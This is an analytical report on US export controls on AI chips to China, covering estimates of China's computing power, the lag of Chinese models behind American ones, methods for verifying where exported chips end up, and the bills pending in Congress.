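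Epoch AI's 10 percent figure is an estimate of the share of the world's AI computing power physically located in China. Its researchers work mainly from customs records, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. According to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

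Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by assigning chip companies' sales to buyers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. Including smuggled chips would probably not change the estimates much. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI considers smuggling unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of China's gap with the big American cloud companies.

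ChinaTalk tried to estimate use, and so included rented chips:

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

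The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the world at the time. The figures for legal purchases are based largely on company accounts. For the rented chips, ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, such as a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, and added a multiplier, which is close to a guess, for projects nobody has found. It then ran a simulation that drew random values from the ranges many times.

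A colleague at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and serve its known models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The ranges are wide, so some of that agreement is probably luck.

A reader of the estimate pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech counted 16-bit operations, or half that many if it counted 8-bit operations. The 16-bit figure is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which excludes the rented chips.

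An unsigned web page, *US vs China*, cites older Epoch AI data that covered much less of the world's capacity, only 10 to 20 percent. The data, from March 2025, showed 850,000 H100 equivalents in American clusters and 110,000 in Chinese ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns readers to treat the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

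H100 equivalents can also mislead because they measure only peak calculating speed. ChinaTalk counts China's roughly 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100s. They would count as about 1.8 million by memory speed, which matters more when a chip generates answers for a few users. China is therefore better equipped to run models than the totals suggest. However, H100 equivalents overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because less mature software leaves more of their calculating power unused.

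The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

One of China's largest AI data centers is a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. It has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to the Epoch AI study *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

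Huawei has not published the number of chips at the site, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from the cooling units visible on the roofs in satellite images. They used the type, size and number of units to estimate how much heat each building can shed. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so they could then estimate how much power each building's computers can draw. They excluded the campus's northern zone, where buildings have too few cooling towers for AI servers.

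That left four buildings with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Blurred fan blades in the images and, at one building, a plume of vapor suggest that three were running by August 2026. From Huawei's sales, and allowing four months for installation, the researchers estimated that the buildings would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

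Horinger's 90 percent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's central figure, that range is 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's total, which is a very large gap even at the high end.

Electricity does not explain the gap in computing capacity between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's current power for computing at 170 megawatts, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18 percent of the power but 7 percent of the computing capacity, so it gets about 40 percent as much computing from each megawatt. China has plenty of energy and can tolerate some of that waste, but it can't make up for the missing chips.

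Under the same assumptions as before, Horinger could in theory still complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, while Colossus 2 could do it in less than three days. The American site's advantage is that it can handle much larger runs, more experiments and more users.

The two sites don't represent all the AI computing power in their countries. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centers likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but they could have missed some. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which a satellite survey of China wouldn't find. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have computing power equivalent to 141,000 H100 chips in early 2028.

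### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage of advanced chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Feith, a former Trump administration official, testified to Congress in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms had publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their ambitions.

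In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders tempered expectations about catching up with the US, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that American labs could devote huge amounts of computing power to new research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers.

These executives have reasons to stress the shortage, since doing so excuses a weaker product and helps persuade Beijing to let in more foreign chips. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, is more convincing because it connects the shortage to a particular flaw. DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power.

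Huawei has the opposite incentive. In 2025 one of its executives claimed that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

DeepSeek has become important to Huawei's effort to replace Nvidia. On September 30, 2026, it released versions of its main software tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the relationship as a trade, since DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and Huawei has no leading lab of its own to prove its chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

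In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips and said the Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. Running a finished model is also an easier test of the chips than training one, because another chip can take over if one fails while answering users, but a failure during training can halt thousands of chips at once.

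There is less evidence on training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim and leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's hardware. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already train a large model, though perhaps more slowly and at greater cost than Nvidia's.

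### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by taking the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and finding how many months earlier an American model first reached it. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that, by this method, Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

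In May 2025, the security research firm Recorded Future (2025) estimated the gap at three to six months, based on test results, user ratings and experts' opinions. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in November 2026 that it could grow to nine months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

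By other measures, the gap appears very small. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 compared the top US and Chinese models using votes from people who saw two models' answers side by side. The index found a difference of 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023, according to *US vs China*. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the Stanford researchers as saying that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead."

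| Date | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 months |
| September 2025 | CAISI | Over 20 percent more software and hacking tasks solved by the best American model |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average since 2023 |
| 2026 | Stanford, cited in *US vs China* | 2.7 percentage points in user votes |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Up to 9 months, as a warning |

The results can all be right, because two models may answer everyday questions about equally well, leaving voters with little preference between them, while only one can finish a long programming job. Brookings finds that American models lead in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long autonomous tasks.

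The estimates in months use different methods, so they don't show that the gap grew from three months to nine. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, concluded that the gap had narrowed dramatically in 2025 but the best American models were still a step ahead. Published results also leave out any stronger models that companies keep private.

Some of Chinese models' capabilities may come from American computing power. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, and so gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. American companies have been trying to stop this. Ahmed lists their crackdown alongside export controls among the pressures on Chinese labs, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to say how much the chip rules contributed.

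### Why a large gap in chips can mean a short lag

A country with a seventh of another's computing power might seem likely to fall years behind. But if both countries' computing power is growing quickly, the smaller one soon reaches the level the larger one has today:

lag in months = 12 × ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(growth per year)

"Growth" here includes better training methods as well as more chips. If each year developers use four times as much computing power and their methods make each operation three times as useful, the combined growth is 12 times a year.

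| Leader's advantage in computing power | Lag |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 (a guess at the ratio without controls) | 5 months |
| 7 to 1 (the two countries' shares since 2022) | 9 months |
| 14 to 1 (Colossus 2 and Horinger) | 13 months |

On these assumptions, the controls have set Chinese developers back about four months. The real figure could easily be twice that or close to zero, because the growth rate and the 3-to-1 ratio are both assumed, and a single lab does not train its models on a whole country's chips. Still, the calculation shows that a short lag isn't good evidence that the controls have failed, because in a fast-moving field even a very large shortage of chips produces a lag of months.

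The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If AI progress doubles in speed, a seven-month lag represents twice as much progress as before.

### Scale or efficiency?

People who think the controls work argue that a country with fewer chips can still train excellent models, but it will train fewer of them, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues for judging the controls by the gap in computing power between the United States and China, since export controls and American investment both aim to widen it. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario, written by a group of forecasters, in which China is three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less computing power. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, wants Washington to tighten the controls for similar reasons.

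Others think scarcity made Chinese developers better at using what they had. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing models that anyone can download, and its *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links limited computing power to efficient models of this kind.

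This dispute became famous in early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and its free app topped the download charts. IFP, an American think tank, discussed whether this was a "Sputnik moment" and noted that people used the app over 800 million times that March, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on just 2,048 H800s in about two months, not counting the earlier experiments it needed to design the model. Many commentators concluded that the controls had backfired, but the H800 had the H100's full processing power, so the episode showed little about what a developer could do without such chips.

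Jin and colleagues have the most systematic evidence for the efficiency argument. They tracked how often developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, made their own copies of language model projects. Around major American policy events, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to chips. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward topics such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

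The increase amounts to one extra copy per project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues present it only as an association. China had promoted open software since at least 2015, and a Chinese company trying to win users from American rivals might give its models away even if it had all the chips it wanted.

Each side's expectations can be compared with what has happened since:

| Expectation | Result by early December 2026 |
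|---|---|
| The gap in computing power grows | Yes: the US share of new capacity rose to 78 percent |
| China stays a few months behind | Broadly yes, by most measures |
| China matches American models during 2025 | Not on hard tasks, though nearly so in user votes |
| Chinese developers turn to efficient, open models | Yes, but the cause is uncertain |
| Chinese chips replace Nvidia's | Partly for running models, much less clearly for training |

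RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected China to match American models in 2025 but did not regard this as proof that the controls had failed. It argued that the lasting American advantage was having far more chips, because a country needs them to use AI throughout its economy.

Both sides expected Chinese AI to lag by a short time, so the lag doesn't show which side is right. Prices are better evidence. In October 2026, Chinese buyers were still paying roughly double for H200 servers on the unofficial market, which they would be unlikely to do if better methods had made up for the chip shortage.

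Efficient methods also spread. Suppose a Chinese lab finds a way to train a model with a third of the computing power. If it keeps the method secret, a 7-to-1 disadvantage shrinks to about 2.3 to 1. If it publishes the method, as DeepSeek often does, American labs can use it too, and the disadvantage returns to 7 to 1. Chinese developers gain users and outside help by publishing, but they give up much of the advantage of being more efficient.

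The claim that China trains fewer large models is harder to check, because companies don't publish every training run. Lin's complaint that customers used up most of Alibaba's chips supports the claim, as does DeepSeek's remark about V3.2.

Sales of the H200 to China could have provided a better test of the controls' effect. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicted that selling three million in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029, and would help its labs close the gap. But BIS approved fewer than a million, and Beijing kept most of those out.

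### Business and military use

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The gap is consistent with a shortage of chips for serving customers. But Chinese companies also charge much less and give many models away, so revenue understates how much people use their models.

Factories and robots may not need the scarcest chips, since many run small models on ordinary hardware. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports on a survey that found China strong in this kind of physical AI. Recorded Future expects the economic contest to depend more on how widely each country uses AI than on who invents the best model, and could not tell which country was ahead. Chip controls do little to stop a Chinese manufacturer from using a model that already exists.

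BIS's original reason for the controls was to limit Chinese military use, but there is less public evidence about their military effects than about any other outcome. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that China wants advanced American chips partly to stay militarily competitive, but does not measure whether the controls have delayed any weapon or intelligence system.

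The controls probably can't prevent ordinary military uses of AI. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fits on a single H20, and China has about 1.5 million of those chips. A few dozen H20s would be enough for a unit that summarizes reports or sorts satellite images. The controls are more likely to matter where armed forces need the very best models or vast numbers of them, as in searching for unknown flaws in an opponent's software. With a seven-month lead, American defenders could find and fix many of those flaws first if they used the time to do so.

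## What would make the controls easier to verify and harder to reverse?

BIS has no routine way to learn where an AI chip ends up once it leaves the seller. The buyer and seller also cannot know whether the rule that governed the sale will still be in force next year. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed remedies for both problems, and some are in the defense bill that congressional leaders released on December 8, 2026.

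### Ten ways to check on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that they think the United States could introduce within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Low | None on site | Staff time | Forged papers |
| Visiting the data center | High | Full | Inspectors and travel | Staged equipment |
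| Fixed cameras in the data center | Medium | Some, during setup | Secure cameras | Faked video |
| Live video tour that an auditor directs | Medium | Some | Staff time on both sides | Faked video |
| Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips | High | Some | Storage and trained staff at embassies | Swapped serial numbers |
| Timing a chip's reply to a server | High | None on site | $2.5–12.5 million a year | Can't see chips in transit |
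| Deeper checks on customers | Medium | None on site | Company-data services | Gaps in the data |
| Audits of those customer checks | Medium | None on site | Auditors | Sellers may leave customers out |
| Comparing a customer's stated use with its business | Low | None on site | Auditors with local knowledge | Plausible front companies |
| Audits of the computing power that cloud companies supply | Medium | Some | Record-keeping | Customers can split work among providers |

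Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. Their high rating for visits seems too high, given that the Supermicro defendants allegedly prepared for one with replica servers. Visits are also expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for high-risk sales and use cheaper methods to decide where to send inspectors. For instance, an auditor on a video tour can ask staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed.

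For random returns, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The number of requests it needs depends mainly on the share of chips that are missing:

chance of catching the owner = 1 − (share still in place)^(number of requests)

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 20 requests have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent are missing, the chance is 18 percent, and BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 percent chance.

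Honest owners could probably tolerate this. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would already replace about 45 a year. Newer chips in liquid-cooled racks may be harder to remove, however. A smuggler could fly a chip or two back from Shenzhen within the deadline, but only if the Chinese customer agreed to give them up.

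Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Checks on registered chips would likewise reveal little about the smuggled chips already in China.

### Who is using the chips?

A company in Shenzhen can also remotely use a chip that stays in Malaysia. Deeper customer checks would cover a buyer's owners, directors and data center addresses, and commercial services can search company records for hidden links to listed firms. These checks might reveal a concealed Chinese parent before a sale, but they can't show what the buyer does afterwards.

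Audits of cloud companies could. The auditor would use billing records and logs to calculate how much work each customer's chips had done:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

The November 2026 rule limits capacity rather than total work, so a data center may supply Chinese companies with 757 H100s indefinitely. At 40 percent of their peak, those chips could perform nearly 10^25 operations in a year, while a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^24. An audit would therefore have to record both capacity and total operations. It would still miss a customer that rents from several providers at once, unless the providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

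BIS lacks the staff for most of this work, so Avellar and Grunewald want it to accredit private auditors. No such system exists yet, although BIS already requires independent laboratory tests of H200s bound for China. Private auditors could cover far more sites than government inspectors. But an auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason to avoid finding problems, so BIS would have to recheck some of the work and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did it badly.

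### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification needs no visit at all. It works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, a long number that the owner can't read.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip.
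5. The server calculates how far away the chip could be.

Because the random number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A replica without the key couldn't produce a valid signature.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

greatest distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip gives:

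200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, because Sanya, on the southern island of Hainan, is about 1,900 kilometers away. A server in Bangkok would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds, because the southern tip of China's Yunnan province is only about 830 kilometers away. But radio signals travel 50 percent faster than light in ordinary fiber, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometers away. Under that assumption, the test would still rule out China from Kuala Lumpur but not from Bangkok.

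Much of the delay may come from sources other than distance. Suppose the chip is 300 kilometers from the server, which accounts for 3 milliseconds. If a roundabout cable route adds 2 milliseconds, network equipment another 2 and the signing 3, the total is 10, which establishes only that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. Sending many requests and using the fastest reply reduces the effect of temporary congestion. Placing servers closer to the data centers helps with the remaining delay.

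A smuggler who deliberately slows the reply can make the result useless but can't make a distant chip look near, so the regulator has to treat slow or missing replies as grounds for an inspection. It would be a mistake to estimate distance from typical internet speeds rather than from the physical limit. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use private fiber lines to shorten the delay, which would make such an estimate too low. Someone who took over the trusted server or extracted a chip's key could fake the result completely.

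The method also works only when the chip is switched on and connected. It would not have tracked servers through a Southeast Asian warehouse, but it could have shown that they had not arrived at the data center that had supposedly bought them.

### Nvidia's position and the security objections

Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which times messages between the chip and servers the company runs. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million. The highest estimate for running the servers is $12.5 million a year, about as much as Nvidia took in every 14 minutes in its latest quarter.

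The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said publicly in March 2026 that tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the mandate, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, Nvidia had already announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that a year later Nvidia planned to make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. If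 that report is right, feasibility is no longer a strong objection to basic location checks.

Security is a better objection to location checks. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that "kill switches" and hidden access points would help hackers. Checking a chip's location by timing its reply does not let anyone switch off the chip, but it requires new firmware, which could contain flaws. A government that can demand these replies may also demand more later.

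More ambitious designs would count a chip's operations or stop it when a license ran out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) compares several. One would spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across an H100, using less than 1 percent of its transistors but leaving each circuit physically exposed. Another would put a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but gives attackers one target. Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the chips into use would take four more years.

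ITIF argues that a mandate would help Beijing claim that American chips contain hidden access points, as it suggested of the H20 in 2025. It would also put off buyers in friendly countries, ITIF says, because they fear that Washington could turn the feature against them. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 made that fear easier to understand. ITIF would instead require companies in "countries of concern" to switch on location checks to get a license. That would miss the typical smuggling route, in which the buyer claims to be an ordinary company in Thailand or Malaysia. But BIS has required licenses for many buyers there since November, so it could attach the same condition to those licenses.

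### What the four bills would do

| Bill | Main provision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Commerce must require a way to detect diversion of exported AI chips | In the defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congress gets power over AI chip exports, and Blackwell sales to China stop for at least 18 months | In the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS gets explicit authority over remote use of chips | House passed it in January; the defense bill has a related requirement |
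| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get chips before Chinese ones | Negotiators dropped it from the previous defense bill; not among this year's three chip measures |

The defense bill's remaining chip measure, the MATCH Act, concerns allied toolmakers. The bill's December text combines a version the committee approved in June with one the House passed in July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Both chambers still had to approve it. Its prospects were good, since Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

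The Chip Security Act may achieve less than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed unanimously in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism," but that could mean facility inspections, company statements or timed replies. If Commerce accepts statements, it will be relying on the kind of promise that smugglers already sign. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects that the inspections would be "periodic," which would let a cheating owner prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Commerce could address it by making the inspections unannounced.

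The Remote Access Security Act matters less since BIS issued its November rule, but that rule works by licensing the chips that go to a data center, and it leaves out data centers in the United States. A law covering remote use itself could include them. Chris McGuire, a former official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would make Commerce require licenses for remote access. BIS could then no longer drop the requirement on its own.

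The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. BIS adopted a weaker form of the idea in January 2026, when it made H200 exporters certify that their Chinese sales would not delay American orders. Such a control comes close to a ban while chips are scarce, but it hardly restricts China once American customers have enough. It also adds paperwork for chipmakers without giving BIS any information about where the exported chips go.

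### Writing the limits into law

BIS can change a rule overnight, but both chambers of Congress and the President normally have to agree to lift a ban written into law, so such a ban is harder to trade away. If the defense bill passes, President Trump will not be able to offer Blackwell chips to Beijing when the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. But a president facing another cutoff of rare earth magnets would have one less concession to offer.

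The Blackwell ban would also be short. If it became law at the end of December, the 18 months would run out in mid-2028. In the earlier example, a $20 million tracing system paid for itself only if the rule lasted five years.

A longer ban would run into the problem of age. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows eightfold in 18 months and about a thousandfold in five years, so a number that Congress picks today could soon restrict chips that hardly matter. Congress could fix a formula instead, but the choice of formula would decide the policy:

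- A limit at half the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's B200 would be about 18,000. It would allow the H200, and it would rise whenever Nvidia released a faster chip, even if China made no progress.
- A limit at the level of Huawei's Ascend 910C would be about 12,500. It would block the H200 and rise only as Chinese chips improved, but American officials would have to measure those chips reliably.

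Even a good formula needs an agency willing to apply it, which the Diffusion Rule did not have.

### Letting Congress review licenses

As first introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to review a proposed chip sale and a chance to block it, much as it can with weapons exports. That precedent is discouraging because Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. It has to pass a resolution that the President can veto, and Trump vetoed three in 2019.

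Review could still change behavior by exposing sales before they go ahead, whereas the license figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November covered chips BIS had already approved. Lawful exporters would face at least a month's delay and the risk that a sale would turn into a political fight. The review would also slow only approvals and would not stop BIS from suddenly tightening a rule.

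ITIF blames much of the instability on a lack of bipartisan support, but that support may be growing. When Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized," and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Huang put profits first (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). However, Shepardson and Freifeld link the chip measures' momentum to the revelations about Huang and Megaspeed, so the agreement may not outlast the scandal.

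### Steadier money and paid informants

BIS depends on yearly appropriations, which makes it hard to hire agents for investigations that last several years. Congress could appropriate enforcement money for several years at once, or let BIS keep the fines it collects. Income from fines would be erratic, because one or two large cases can make up most of a year's total, and an agency that relied on them would have reason to prefer large settlements to preventing violations. Multi-year funding avoids these problems but gives a later Congress less control over a program that works badly.

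Rewards for informants would cost little up front. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar program for chip smuggling in 2025. At the commission's rates, an informant would have received between $25 million and $76 million of the $252 million Applied Materials penalty.

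The earlier example of a smuggler with 100 servers shows how this might work. The smuggler gained $45 million and risked a fine of $80 million, so the fine alone would deter only if the chance of being caught were above 56 percent. Suppose ten people know about the scheme and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent

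If a reward doubles each person's chance to 10 percent, the figure rises to 65 percent. These chances are invented, and a tip does not always lead to a fine.

Rewards also attract weak and malicious tips, and BIS already has more leads than it can handle. Employees might skip their company's compliance office to claim the money. If the smuggler is a shell company abroad, BIS may never collect the fine that would fund the reward.

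### Selling to China on a schedule

ITIF thinks a stable policy requires looser restrictions. It proposes banning sales to organizations on the Entity List or the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and letting other Chinese companies order each new American chip after a fixed wait of six or 12 months. The government would stop taking a share of the revenue. American chipmakers would earn more to spend on research, and Chinese rivals would struggle to build sales at home.

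With a fixed wait, companies could plan ahead, the limit would never go out of date, and Nvidia would have no reason to design special chips for China. But it would be far looser than current policy. Under it, Chinese buyers could already have ordered the B200, which has more than twice the H200's processing power, and ITIF proposes no cap on how many they could buy.

The plan's two halves also conflict. Tencent and Alibaba are on the Defense Department's list, and together they account for about a quarter of the AI chips that BIS had approved for China by November 2026. ITIF's plan would therefore exclude some of the customers whose money is supposed to pay for American research.

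ITIF made its case in December 2025, before anyone could see how Beijing would respond to a more open policy. Since then, Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed. Under ITIF's plan, Washington could decide when American chips became available, but Beijing would still control how many of them Chinese companies could buy.
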